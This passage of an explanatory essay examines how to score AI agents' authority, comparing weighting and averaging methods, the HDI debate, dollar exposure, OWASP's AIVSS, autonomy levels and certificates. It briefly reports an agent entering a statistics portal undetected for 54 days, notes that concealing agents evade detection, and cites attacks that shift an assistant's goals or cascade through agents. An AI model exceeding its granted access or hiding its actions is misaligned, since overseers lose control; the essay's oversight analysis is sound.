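Multiplying components is safe when zero means none and twice the number means twice the amount, as with dollars, hours or the share of actions that nobody reviewed. Scaled scores often lack these properties. If the company raised the bottom of its logarithmic scale from $1 to $10, the indexer's $4 a day would score zero, and any product that included that score would also be zero.

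### Choosing the weights

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Most composite indices give every component the same weight, as bank regulators do with the broad categories in their score for the largest banks. Equal weighting is also a judgement, and it may hide a lack of evidence for better weights. Its effect depends on how the components are grouped. If the company split access into reading and changing but left the other three components whole, access would have two-fifths of the weight instead of a quarter.

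In the example, two easily defended choices of weights produce opposite rankings. If irreversibility counts twice as much as each other component, the payments agent scores 0.58, the coding agent 0.50 and the indexer 0.42. If access counts double instead, the indexer scores 0.58, the coding agent 0.50 and the payments agent 0.44.

The choice of weights affects rankings in real indices, though less than in an example built around a tie. The OECD applied several weighting methods to an index of technological achievement that combines eight indicators for 23 countries. Factor analysis, which derives weights from how the indicators move together, gave high-technology exports 6% of the weight. A method in which experts compare the indicators in pairs gave those exports 21%. South Korea ranked fifth with factor analysis and second with the expert comparisons, while the Netherlands fell from sixth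 to eleventh. Finland came first with every method.

People who assign weights tend to think about importance, but in a weighted average the weights act as exchange rates between components. If irreversibility has twice the weight of access, raising an agent's irreversibility score by 0.1 offsets lowering its access score by 0.2. Few people would know whether they agreed with that exchange until they saw it applied to a real agent.

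Conjoint analysis avoids asking them about weights at all. Experts say which of several complete cases they would put higher, and an analyst infers the weights from their answers. Suppose the company's auditors agree that the payments agent has more authority than the indexer. With *w* for each weight, and A, I, R and U for access, irreversibility, resources and unsupervised rate, a weighted average agrees with them only if

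0.8*w*<sub>I</sub> + 0.5*w*<sub>R</sub> > 0.7*w*<sub>A</sub> + 0.6*w*<sub>U</sub>.

Equal weights make the two sides equal, which gives the same tie as before. Each further comparison rules out more sets of weights, and if the auditors' answers rule out every set, a weighted average can't represent what they think. This seems to be the most practical method for a company because its auditors already have opinions about particular agents, though the weights will depend on which auditors it asks.

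### Why an index of capability can estimate its weights

For some indices, the data can do most of this work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of tests of AI models into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, resembles a method for comparing students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

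*score* = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Two tests, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Other things being equal, an ARC-AGI score therefore says more about a model in that range and has more influence on its estimated capability.

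Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It chooses the tests, the shape of the curve and two reference points (130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5), but not how much each test counts.

Correlations between test scores can be used to set the weights because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 tests, and it was still 0.68 between tests from different categories. The natural explanation is that general capability drives scores on all the tests. Tests that track it closely should get more weight, and the correlations show which ones do.

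An agent's authority consists of its budget and access, rather than being an underlying trait that produces them. If a company doubles the budget, the agent's authority rises even if its access stays the same. A lack of correlation between budget and access is therefore no reason to give the budget less weight.

Estimating the weights anyway would give strange results. In the example, agents with high access also have high unsupervised rates, but they score low on irreversibility and resources. A method that finds the main pattern in these scores would give access and the unsupervised rate positive weights and the other two negative ones. The resulting "authority" score would measure how much an agent resembles the indexer, and an agent's score would fall if its payments became harder to recover. With thousands of agents, all four components might be positively correlated, perhaps because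 cautious companies restrict everything at once, in which case the estimated weights would mostly reflect caution.

A single number is disputed even for capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main pattern accounts for about half the variation in scores, and that a weaker second pattern separates Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at acting as agents but less good at vision and mathematics, from the rest. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the model behind Epoch's index to four kinds of skill. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on Epoch's index depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ. Epoch can at least check its assumptions by predicting test scores, whereas a company has no separate measurement of authority against which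 to check the weights it gives to the components.

### Compensation and the Human Development Index

In a weighted average, a high score on one component can fully compensate for a low score on another. The OECD gives the example of two countries scored on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, the other scores 6 on all four, and both average 6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. It also rises more when a low score improves than when a high one does. Adding one point to one of the first country's low scores raises its geometric mean by 19%, while adding one point to any of the second country's scores raises its mean by 4%.

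The Human Development Index changed from one mean to the other in 2010. It combines scaled scores for health, education and income, which are *H*, *E* and *Y* here. As Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out, the formula went from

(*H* + *E* + *Y*)/3 to (*H·E·Y*)^(1/3).

Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the UN office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, a gain in health counted the same regardless of how healthy a country already was. Critics had long objected to that, and the new formula makes gains count for more in components where a country has less.

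Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates this created. To keep the product *H·E·Y* constant after a small loss of health, the income score has to rise by *Y*/*H* times that loss. If a country's income score is close to zero, a tiny gain in income therefore makes up for a large loss of life expectancy. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that the new index valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and at about $9,000 in the richest. The second figure is over 17,000 times the first, although average income was only 460 times as high in the richest country. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person a year but shortened lives by a year would raise the country's score.

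The index also changed its minimum and maximum values in 2010, but Ravallion found that the large drop in the value it placed on longevity came from the switch of mean, which lowered that value in all but eight of 169 countries. The new index valued schooling too highly, however. Ravallion later calculated that it valued an extra year of schooling at many times the economic return.

Rodríguez had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism, arguing that the index measures people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be) and doesn't put a price on their lives. Income adds little to capabilities in rich countries, so it takes a lot of income to match a year of life there. Rodríguez also thought critics had exaggerated the effect on Africa, whose index was 62.3% of the world figure with the new formula and would have been 64.1% with the old one.

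The reply explains the $9,000 but not the 51 cents. Even for an index of capabilities, it is hard to believe that 51 cents a year adds as much to what a Zimbabwean can do as another year of life. In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion accepted that full compensation had been dubious but maintained that the new formula unduly marked down the poorest countries. His proposed alternative isn't clearly better. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that it has more sensible exchange rates than the Human Development Index but produces less sensible rankings. UNDP has kept the geometric mean. Anyone designing an index should evidently check both its rankings and its exchange rates, because a formula can do well on only one of them.

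### Which mean suits authority

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to a larger family. The quadratic mean, for instance, averages the squares of the scores and takes the square root, so high scores count for more. At the far end of the family is the highest single score, which ignores everything else. The three agents come out differently each time:

| | Indexer | Payments agent | Coding agent |
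|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic mean | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The coding agent ranks first under the geometric mean and last under the quadratic mean. The Human Development Index uses the geometric mean because it lowers the scores of countries with uneven results, such as high income and poor health, and that unevenness is a problem. In an authority index, a high score means an agent needs attention, so lowering the scores of uneven agents makes a payments agent with nearly irreversible actions look safer than an agent that is moderate on every component.

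A geometric mean gives companies an odd incentive. The OECD notes that a country scored this way gains most by improving its weakest scores, which is what the United Nations would want. A company that wants to lower its payments agent's score also gains most by reducing the component that is already lowest. Cutting access from 0.2 to 0.1 has the same effect as cutting irreversibility from 0.9 to 0.45. The company would probably remove a minor permission and leave the payments as hard to recover as before.

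There is still a good argument for multiplying, because an average assumes that each component contributes separately. The OECD points out that this is often unrealistic. In laboratory experiments, several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. The components of an agent's authority interact too. Fast, unsupervised action is harmless if the agent has no access to anything, and broad access matters less if a person checks every step.

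Resources and access can substitute for each other. An agent with no money can still delete a database, but the geometric mean would score it zero because it has no budget. A formula could account for this by multiplying the higher of the access and resource scores by irreversibility and the unsupervised rate, then taking the cube root. This gives the payments agent 0.55, the coding agent 0.50 and the indexer 0.43, which is probably the order most auditors would choose. That agreement is weak evidence for the formula, since people can pick a formula that produces the order they already had in mind. The formula would also have to do well on agents its designers hadn't seen.

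The highest single score allows no compensation between components, so it suits a threshold. If a company requires a review of any agent with a component above 0.8, the indexer and the payments agent both need one. It is much less suitable for tracking, because the payments agent's budget could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 on the company's scale (roughly $4,000 to $250,000 a day) without changing its score.

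The OECD describes another way to prevent compensation, which is to compare cases in pairs by which one is ahead on more of the weighted indicators, then find the ranking that best fits the results. With equal weights, every pair of the three agents ties because each agent in the pair is ahead on two components. The ties reflect how little the scores settle, but they won't help an auditor who has time to examine only one of the agents.

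### Discounting authority by constraint

Political scientists have faced a similar problem with government agencies, which have powers and are subject to checks on how they use them. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, measured how much discretion 257 important American laws gave the executive branch. Their formula is

*d* = *r* − *c*, where *c* = (*k*/14)·*r*.

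Here *r* is the share of a law's major provisions that delegate authority, and *k* is the number of types of constraint in the law, from a list of 14 that includes spending limits, expiry dates, public hearings and approval by Congress. The formula simplifies to *d* = *r*(1 − *k*/14). If a law delegates authority in 40% of its major provisions and contains seven types of constraint, its discretion is 0.20. Constraints cannot remove more power than the law grants, so the result stays between 0 and 1. On average, the laws delegated authority in 28% of their major provisions and contained 31% of the types of constraint, and their average discretion was 0.18.

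A company could adapt this by letting *r* be the share of its functions that an agent may use and *k* the number of checks from a fixed list that apply to the agent. Reporting *r* and *k* alongside the score *d* would show why *d* changed. For example, Epstein and O'Halloran found that discretion declined between 1947 and 1992 because constraints increased while delegation stayed roughly constant.

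The index's weakness is that it counts provisions and constraints without weighting them by importance. An appropriation for an Inter-American aid programme scored 1.00, while the law that created NASA scored 0.51. A reporting requirement reduces measured discretion as much as a congressional veto does, by one fourteenth, and a constraint on one provision is applied to all of them. Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, questions whether the constraint ratio is valid and notes that researchers have been abandoning it. Some now separate constraints on a whole law from those tied to particular provisions. Bolton and Thrower (2015) credit the measure with treating discretion as dependent on both delegation and constraint, but fault it for omitting key aspects of the laws it covers.

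These faults would be worse for agents. A company could halve an agent's score by adding seven checks that nobody carries out properly, such as approval prompts that staff accept without reading. A better index would discount each permission separately, by the share of errors that its own checks catch in tests.

### Keeping the dimensions apart

A company can also keep the components separate. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that records an agent's authority as a profile with many dimensions, including its permissions, spending limits, required approvals and power to delegate. The person or organisation the agent acts for declares a ceiling, and the agent's current profile must stay under it.

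One profile is contained in another if it is no more permissive in any dimension. This orders some profiles but leaves others incomparable. A change to an agent's authority can therefore be an expansion, a contraction or a sideways move that widens some dimensions and narrows others. Suppose a company authorises a trading agent to act alone on the assumption that markets are calm. During a severe disruption, the software can lower the agent's trading limits or make it ask a person before each trade, even though the agent has not changed. Both changes can be identified as contractions without weighting the dimensions.

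Each change also increases a version number, so the software can reject an order the agent placed under its old limits. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. The version number goes up whether the agent gains or loses authority, so it isn't a score.

No two of the three agents in the example can be ranked, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. This would be common, especially with longer profiles. If the dimensions were unrelated, the chance that two agents could be ranked would be 2^(1−*n*) with *n* dimensions, or one in eight with four dimensions and about one in 500 with ten. Profiles are therefore a poor way to decide which of 200 agents to audit first.

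Comparing agents on each dimension separately works much better for tracking the same agents over time than for comparing different agents, because most changes to permissions probably affect only one or two dimensions. A company could report that since last year 60 of its agents had gained permissions, 20 had lost permissions, and 15 had gained some and lost others. These counts don't depend on weights or a scale, but they treat a slightly higher spending limit and the right to run any program as equal gains.

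### Exposure in dollars

For agents that handle money, the components can be combined in a unit people already understand. The following formula is an illustration and no regulator uses it:

*exposure* = *n·u·V·ℓ·T*,

where *n* is the number of actions per hour, *u* the share that nobody reviews first, *V* the average value of an action, *ℓ* the share of that value the company couldn't recover, and *T* the number of hours before somebody would notice a problem. For an agent that makes 200 payments an hour, 90% of them unreviewed, at an average of $50, with 20% of the money irrecoverable and six hours to detection, exposure is

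200 × 0.9 × $50 × 0.2 × 6 = $10,800.

Over six hours the agent could make $54,000 of unreviewed payments, but a $5,000 spending cap for that period would limit the irrecoverable part to $1,000.

Multiplying is legitimate here because every factor has a true zero and the units cancel to leave dollars. There are also no weights to choose, because the arithmetic determines how the factors trade off. Halving the time to detection reduces exposure as much as halving the number of payments, so the company can pick whichever is cheaper. Exposure assumes that every unreviewed payment goes wrong until somebody notices, so it isn't a forecast. If only 1% did, the expected loss would be $108.

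Multiplying averages can also misstate exposure. Suppose half the payments are for $10 and fully recoverable, while the other half are for $90 and 40% irrecoverable. The average payment is still $50 and the average irrecoverable share is still 20%, which multiply to $10. But the average irrecoverable amount is actually $18, so the true exposure is $19,440. The company should calculate exposure separately for each type of payment and add the results.

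The time to detection, *T*, is the hardest factor to estimate in advance, and it can outweigh all the others. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's entry into the Australian statistics portal. If the payments went unnoticed for that long and had no cap, exposure would be about $2.3 million. A company could estimate *T* by planting false payments and measuring how long its staff take to find them, but an agent that concealed its actions would take longer to catch.

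The formula also works only for losses that have a price. The indexer moves almost no money, so its exposure is close to zero even though it could leak nearly every document in the company. The company could put a dollar value on each leaked document, but that would again mean choosing a weight, and a bad choice could be as hard to defend as 51 cents for a year of life. The company could instead report two separate figures for each agent, the dollars it could lose and the number of records it could disclose.

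## Scores already proposed for AI agents

The formulas for authority so far have been illustrations, but researchers and one security organisation have published scores for AI agents that overlap with them. Their designers wanted to measure autonomy, the severity of security flaws, the risk an agent poses to a bank, or progress towards human-level AI, rather than authority. But all of these scores rate something close to access or supervision, so a company might be tempted to use one to measure authority.

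### Reading an agent's code

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers write the software that passes the text to tools, returns the results and controls when the agent stops. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate an agent by reading this software without running it, which takes few resources and can't do any damage. They tried the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

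They rate five attributes on three levels. Actions and environment describe the agent's impact, while the other three describe oversight:

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Sealed off from the machine it runs on | Open access to that machine and the internet |
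| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the rating depends on a few settings. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether the agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never.

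Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, five chosen for popularity and five for significance. Eight let agents run any code, seven gave them open access to the internet and the host machine, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept at least some logs.

Cihon and colleagues don't combine the five ratings into a total, so they can't always rank one application above another. An application called Letta got the highest rating for actions, environment, orchestration and human involvement. GraphRAG, which reasons over a collection of data, got the middle rating for actions and the lowest for the other three. But GraphRAG rated higher than Letta on the fifth attribute, because it only keeps logs while Letta offers its users a dashboard or explanations. Comparing the two attribute by attribute therefore gives no ranking, even though hardly anyone would doubt that Letta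 is more autonomous. Scoring the levels as 0, 1 and 2 and adding them would give Letta 8 and GraphRAG 2.

The raters agreed fairly well overall (kappa of 0.64) but much less on actions (0.30). Stein's experts agreed about as little when they sorted tools into narrow and general. Both tasks involve judging how much an agent's tools let it do, which seems to be the hardest part of an agent to rate consistently. Rating it by code inspection is particularly difficult because developers can add their own tools or bring in a second framework.

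Human involvement can also be hard to judge from code, because a single application may contain several agents, one of which talks to the user while the rest work unattended. Cihon and colleagues describe two such applications, GraphRAG and Dream Team, but gave GraphRAG the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and Dream Team the highest.

The main weakness of code inspection as a measure of authority is that the code is only part of a deployment. The same software can run under an administrator's account in one company and a guest's account in another. Some of the ten applications, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build agents with very different degrees of autonomy. Code inspection is therefore better evidence of what a developer made possible than of the authority a company has granted.

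It could still be useful for following trends, since a researcher could read thousands of public programs this way. More than 2,300 other programs depended on AutoGen at the time. In the pilot, developers using AutoGen mostly kept its default settings, although Composio consistently overrode the default so that agents ran code outside their sealed environment. A framework's developers can therefore change the supervision of many agents at once by changing a default.

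### An uplift on a security score

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much damage would follow. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS to agents in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In March, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which appears to be the current one, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

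The system is based on the idea that an agent makes an ordinary flaw more dangerous. If an attacker can trick a passive reporting tool into revealing a database, the damage may stop there, but an agent with the same flaw might also email the data to a competitor. The calculation starts with the flaw's CVSS score, *B*, and adds an uplift that closes part of the gap between *B* and 10:

*uplift* = (10 − *B*)·(*F*/10)·*t*

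*score* = (*B* + *uplift*)·*m*.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each of which an assessor scores as 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy
- control of external tools
- reliance on natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory that persists between sessions
- the ability to change identity
- interaction with other agents
- self-modification

For tools, read-only access scores 0, a restricted mix of reading and writing scores 0.5, and broad control of systems such as cloud accounts or industrial equipment scores 1.

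The multiplier *t* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an exploit, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor *m* is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection. OWASP recommends defaults of 0.97 for *t* and 1 for *m*.

In one of its worked cases, a cascading failure, an attacker sends a crafted message to a customer service agent, which passes it on and causes the agents behind it to fail. The flaw has a CVSS score of 7.1, and the ten factors add up to 8, including a full point for autonomy. With the default values, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, which brings the score to 9.35, rounded to 9.4. OWASP calls any score of 9.0 or above "Critical".

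If a person had to approve every action these agents take, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0 and the factor sum from 8 to 7. The uplift would then be 1.97 and the score 9.1, which is still in the top band, "Critical". Each factor can add at most a tenth of the remaining gap, so none can change the score by more than one point. To get this case out of the top band, the company would have to remove all autonomy and also lower another factor by half a point.

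The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. Partial protection would lower the original 9.4 to 7.8, and strong protection would lower it to 6.3. The latter is below the flaw's own CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. With strong protection, no agent can score above 6.7, or "Medium", whatever it controls. An assessor could reasonably count human approval as a strong protection instead of as a lack of autonomy, and the same safeguard would then lower the score to 6.3 instead of 9.1. OWASP says the 0.67 factor for strong protection is provisional and will be adjusted as organisations report how well their protections work.

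The uplift also gives very different cases similar scores. OWASP scores ten invented scenarios, whose CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. After the uplift they range from 7.1 to 10, and seven of the ten are "Critical". OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal, so an agent that wrongly shuts off a city's water (9.2) and one that reuses an administrator's old login (9.7) are equally urgent. A security team with time to fix only two problems would get little help choosing them.

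OWASP also warns against averaging the scores, because they only rank flaws. (The three-point ratings that the formula adds together are also only rankings.) A company therefore has no overall score for an agent with five flaws, let alone for a department with fifty agents.

An agent with no known flaw gets no score, so a payments agent with unlimited access to the company's bank account would remain unscored until somebody found a flaw in its software. The agent's own properties may then contribute more to the score than the flaw does. In another of OWASP's cases, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals over a long conversation. The flaw scores 2.1, and the uplift for the agent's properties is 5.0, which brings the final score to 7.1. OWASP recommends restricting the agent in such cases, since patching the flaw would make little difference.

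If a company set *B* to zero, the remaining score, 0.97 times the factor sum, would be a poor measure of authority, and OWASP doesn't propose using it as one. Only about half of the factors concern what an agent is in a position to do. Opacity and unpredictability, for instance, make an agent harder to supervise but don't give it access to anything. Assessors also rate the factors for a particular flaw, so in the case of the shifted goals the assistant gets 0 for tools because the attack doesn't involve them.

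### The Degree of Autonomy score

Banks keep inventories of the statistical models they use, such as those that assess loan applicants, and examine the most consequential ones more closely. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose extending this practice to agents with a Degree of Autonomy score:

*R* = 0.6·*I*·*A* + 0.4·*T*.

*I* is the agent's impact, from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that can change a trading system without human confirmation. *A* is its autonomy, from 1 if a person approves every action to 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. *T* adds up the agent's tools, weighted by what they do:

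| Tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes | 5 |

The tool score *T* has a maximum of 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in the top risk tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest. An agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, scores 30 + 5.2 = 35.2.

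The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from inflating the score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that indexes a bank's documents, with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding impact times autonomy to the uncapped tool score, without weights, would give 2 + 30 = 32. That would rank the agent eighth of the 17 in their inventory, ahead of one that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, it scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and falls in the lowest tier.

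But four irreversible tools also reach the cap, so an agent that can execute trades, wire money, grant credit and delete records gets the same tool score as one with forty read-only tools. A fifth irreversible tool would not raise that score. The rest of the formula will usually give two such agents different scores if their impact is rated correctly. The head of the business line, who may want the agent approved, rates the impact, and the chief risk officer countersigns. A separate cap on read-only tools would keep them from inflating the score while still counting additional irreversible tools.

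The number of tools alone can raise some agents to a higher tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj say it never can. It can't raise an agent like the indexer, because the tool term adds at most 8 points. But an agent with an impact of 7, an autonomy of 3 and no tools scores 12.6, which is in the lowest tier, and fourteen internal read-only tools would raise its score to 15.4, which is in the middle tier. Seven of the 17 agents in the inventory would drop a tier if their tools didn't count.

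Human approval has a far greater effect here than in OWASP's system. If a person had to approve everything the trading agent did, its autonomy would fall to 1 and its score from 35.2 to 11.2. Any agent whose actions all need approval stays in the lowest tier, because even with the highest impact and tool scores it would get only 6 + 8 = 14. A bank could therefore move its most powerful agents into the lowest tier by adding approvals that nobody takes seriously. Supervision also counts twice, because an impact score of 10 already requires that no human confirms the agent's changes.

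The tool weights are the best idea in this score for an authority index. They separate reversible changes from irreversible ones, a distinction that neither Cihon and colleagues nor OWASP makes. A tool for wiring money gets the same weight whether its limit is $50 or $5 million, but the weights are still a reasonable start on measuring granted authority.

A second calculation accounts for dependencies between agents. An agent's score rises by 15 for each upstream agent that has failed its checks and by 5 for each one the bank has blocked as a result. When the trading agent fails in the simulation, the score of an agent that only formats reports rises from 4.8 to 29.8. This increase is a useful warning, but it doesn't belong in a measure of authority, because the formatting agent can't do anything new.

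All 17 agents and their ratings are invented. The simulation tests how a failure spreads through the inventory and whether monitoring detects changes in an agent's reasoning. It doesn't test whether agents with high scores cause larger losses, and Narayanan and Nagaraj say a bank would need to set the cap from its own operating data.

### An index that mostly measures capability

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a broader score called the AAI-Index, short for Autonomous AI. It has ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy about the world and economic throughput. Each has a score *x* between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*. The index is their weighted geometric mean,

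*index* = (*x*<sub>1</sub>^*w*<sub>1</sub> · *x*<sub>2</sub>^*w*<sub>2</sub> · … · *x*<sub>10</sub>^*w*<sub>10</sub>)^(1/*W*),

where *W* is the sum of the weights. Most axes have a weight of 1, but self-revision has 1.5 and physical action 0.5. For agents that are only software, physical action drops out and planning, memory and tool use get slightly more weight.

Several axes measure performance in tests, although their names suggest authority. The autonomy score depends on how many actions an agent takes without interruption, up to a limit. If the limit is 100 and the agent takes 50 on every task, it gets 0.5 before a final rescaling. The tool score depends on how many of the necessary kinds of tool the agent uses and how often it succeeds after the tools' interfaces change. Neither score depends on what a company lets the agent do. The contract reader and the invoice payer that run on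 the same model would get the same score if they took the same tests.

Economic throughput comes closest to measuring controllable resources. It divides the number of tasks an agent completes in an hour by the cost of that hour, so an agent that spends ten times as much to do the same work scores lower. In an authority index, the larger budget would instead raise the score.

Because the index is a geometric mean, a payments agent that never modifies itself would score zero, however much money it controlled. Chojecki illustrates the index with four made-up types of agent, but the results don't follow the formula. A tool-using agent with a zero for self-revision gets 0.40, which matches the plain average of its nine scores, instead of the zero the formula gives. A scripted bot has the highest autonomy of the four, at 0.98, but the lowest index, at 0.13. That order is sensible for capability,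 but a company whose scripted bot pays the entire staff unsupervised would need a different index to measure the bot's authority.

Chojecki states that the paper evaluates no real agents and leaves the tasks for doing so to later work. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), published a month later, makes the single number optional. It defines the index as a list with one score for each family of skills, such as reasoning or memory. Each score is the agent's worst result across the test sets in that family. This removes the problem of the zero, but the index still describes only what an agent is able to do.

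Chojecki also proposes a "delegability frontier", which shows the best quality of work an agent can produce for each amount of human help. This could help a company decide how much authority to grant. If an agent reaches the required quality with one intervention per task but not without any, the company has a reason to keep a person involved. The frontier doesn't measure the consequences of mistakes, so the company would also need to know whether it could undo them.

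### What the scores would miss

Suppose a company raises its accounts agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $10 million and changes nothing else. Code inspection would give the same result if the limit is in the bank's settings. OWASP's system scores an agent only if it has a known flaw, and even then a higher rating for tools could add at most half a point. The Degree of Autonomy score would change only if somebody revised the impact rating by hand, and the AAI-Index wouldn't change.

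The scores cover the four components of authority very unevenly:

| Score | Breadth of access | Unsupervised action | Reversibility | Controllable resources | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Types of action and environment | Settings for human input, not a rate | No | Limits on computing power only | Code of ten real applications |
| OWASP | Three-point rating for tools | Three-point rating for autonomy | No | Interaction with other agents only | Ten invented scenarios |
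| Degree of Autonomy | Declared tools, up to a cap | Five-point rating for autonomy | Weights for tools | Only through the impact rating | 17 simulated agents |
| AAI-Index | Skill with tools, not access | Uninterrupted actions in tests | No | Spending lowers the score | Four made-up types of agent |

Only Cihon and colleagues rated real software, and they didn't examine deployments with particular accounts, budgets and users. None of the four proposals compares its scores with the harm agents later caused. A company with a few hundred agents could start by scoring them all and recording the losses and near misses they cause over a year. The results would show whether any of these scores predicts trouble better than a simple list of which agents can move money or delete data.

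## Autonomy levels compared with a composite index

An autonomy level is a rank on a scale that describes how a system and a human divide a task. Levels are much easier to assign than the composite scores proposed for agents, because an assessor mainly has to check what the human does, such as approving a payment before the agent sends it.

The idea comes from work on remote-controlled undersea machines, for which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT proposed ten levels of automation in 1978. *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments* (Donald, Gavriel and colleagues, 2023) summarises the scale as running from full human control at level 1 to full computer control at level 10. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time.

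The best-known levels are for cars and come from SAE International, an engineering association. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car alerts them. At level 4, the car needs no driver in certain areas or conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. The human's role is the same at levels 4 and 5, but the car can drive in more places at level 5, so even this scale mixes human supervision with where the car can operate.

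### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define each level by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it | Acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Either side can hand over control |
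| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work | A way to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and approves consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

They illustrate the levels with one agent that is asked each time to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, it drafts a plan and asks which literature to explore. At level 4, it might only ask for a password and confirm the report's format, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report without asking anything. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level, which supports the claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy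 separately from its capability.

An AI system can have a high autonomy level but little authority. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can only use a calculator.

A low level doesn't guarantee human supervision either, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. A payments agent could be at level 4 because a second agent approves its payments. Under the earlier definition of *U*, all those payments would count as unsupervised.

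### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, non-profit or company could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

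A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. That is an advantage over permission settings, which can stay the same when a company replaces the model. But raising a payment limit in the bank's settings might not require a renewal, since the agent would still ask for approval in the same situations.

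Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". Suppose the certifier requires success on 80% of tasks. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches 80%, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a user starts approving and rejecting its actions, as at level 4, and gets more involved in each round until the agent passes. Identifying a level 1 agent this way would take five rounds, so the certifier could start from a guess instead.

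This test partly measures skill. An agent that never consults anyone and succeeds on only 30% of its tasks would fail the first round and so miss level 5, even though its user can only watch. A company would want a warning about such an agent, so the certifier should also record whether an agent acts without permission, however badly it performs.

Neighbouring levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. The level 4 agent would pass a safety test run without a user, although a single click would give it the same power as the level 5 agent.

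### Levels of permission

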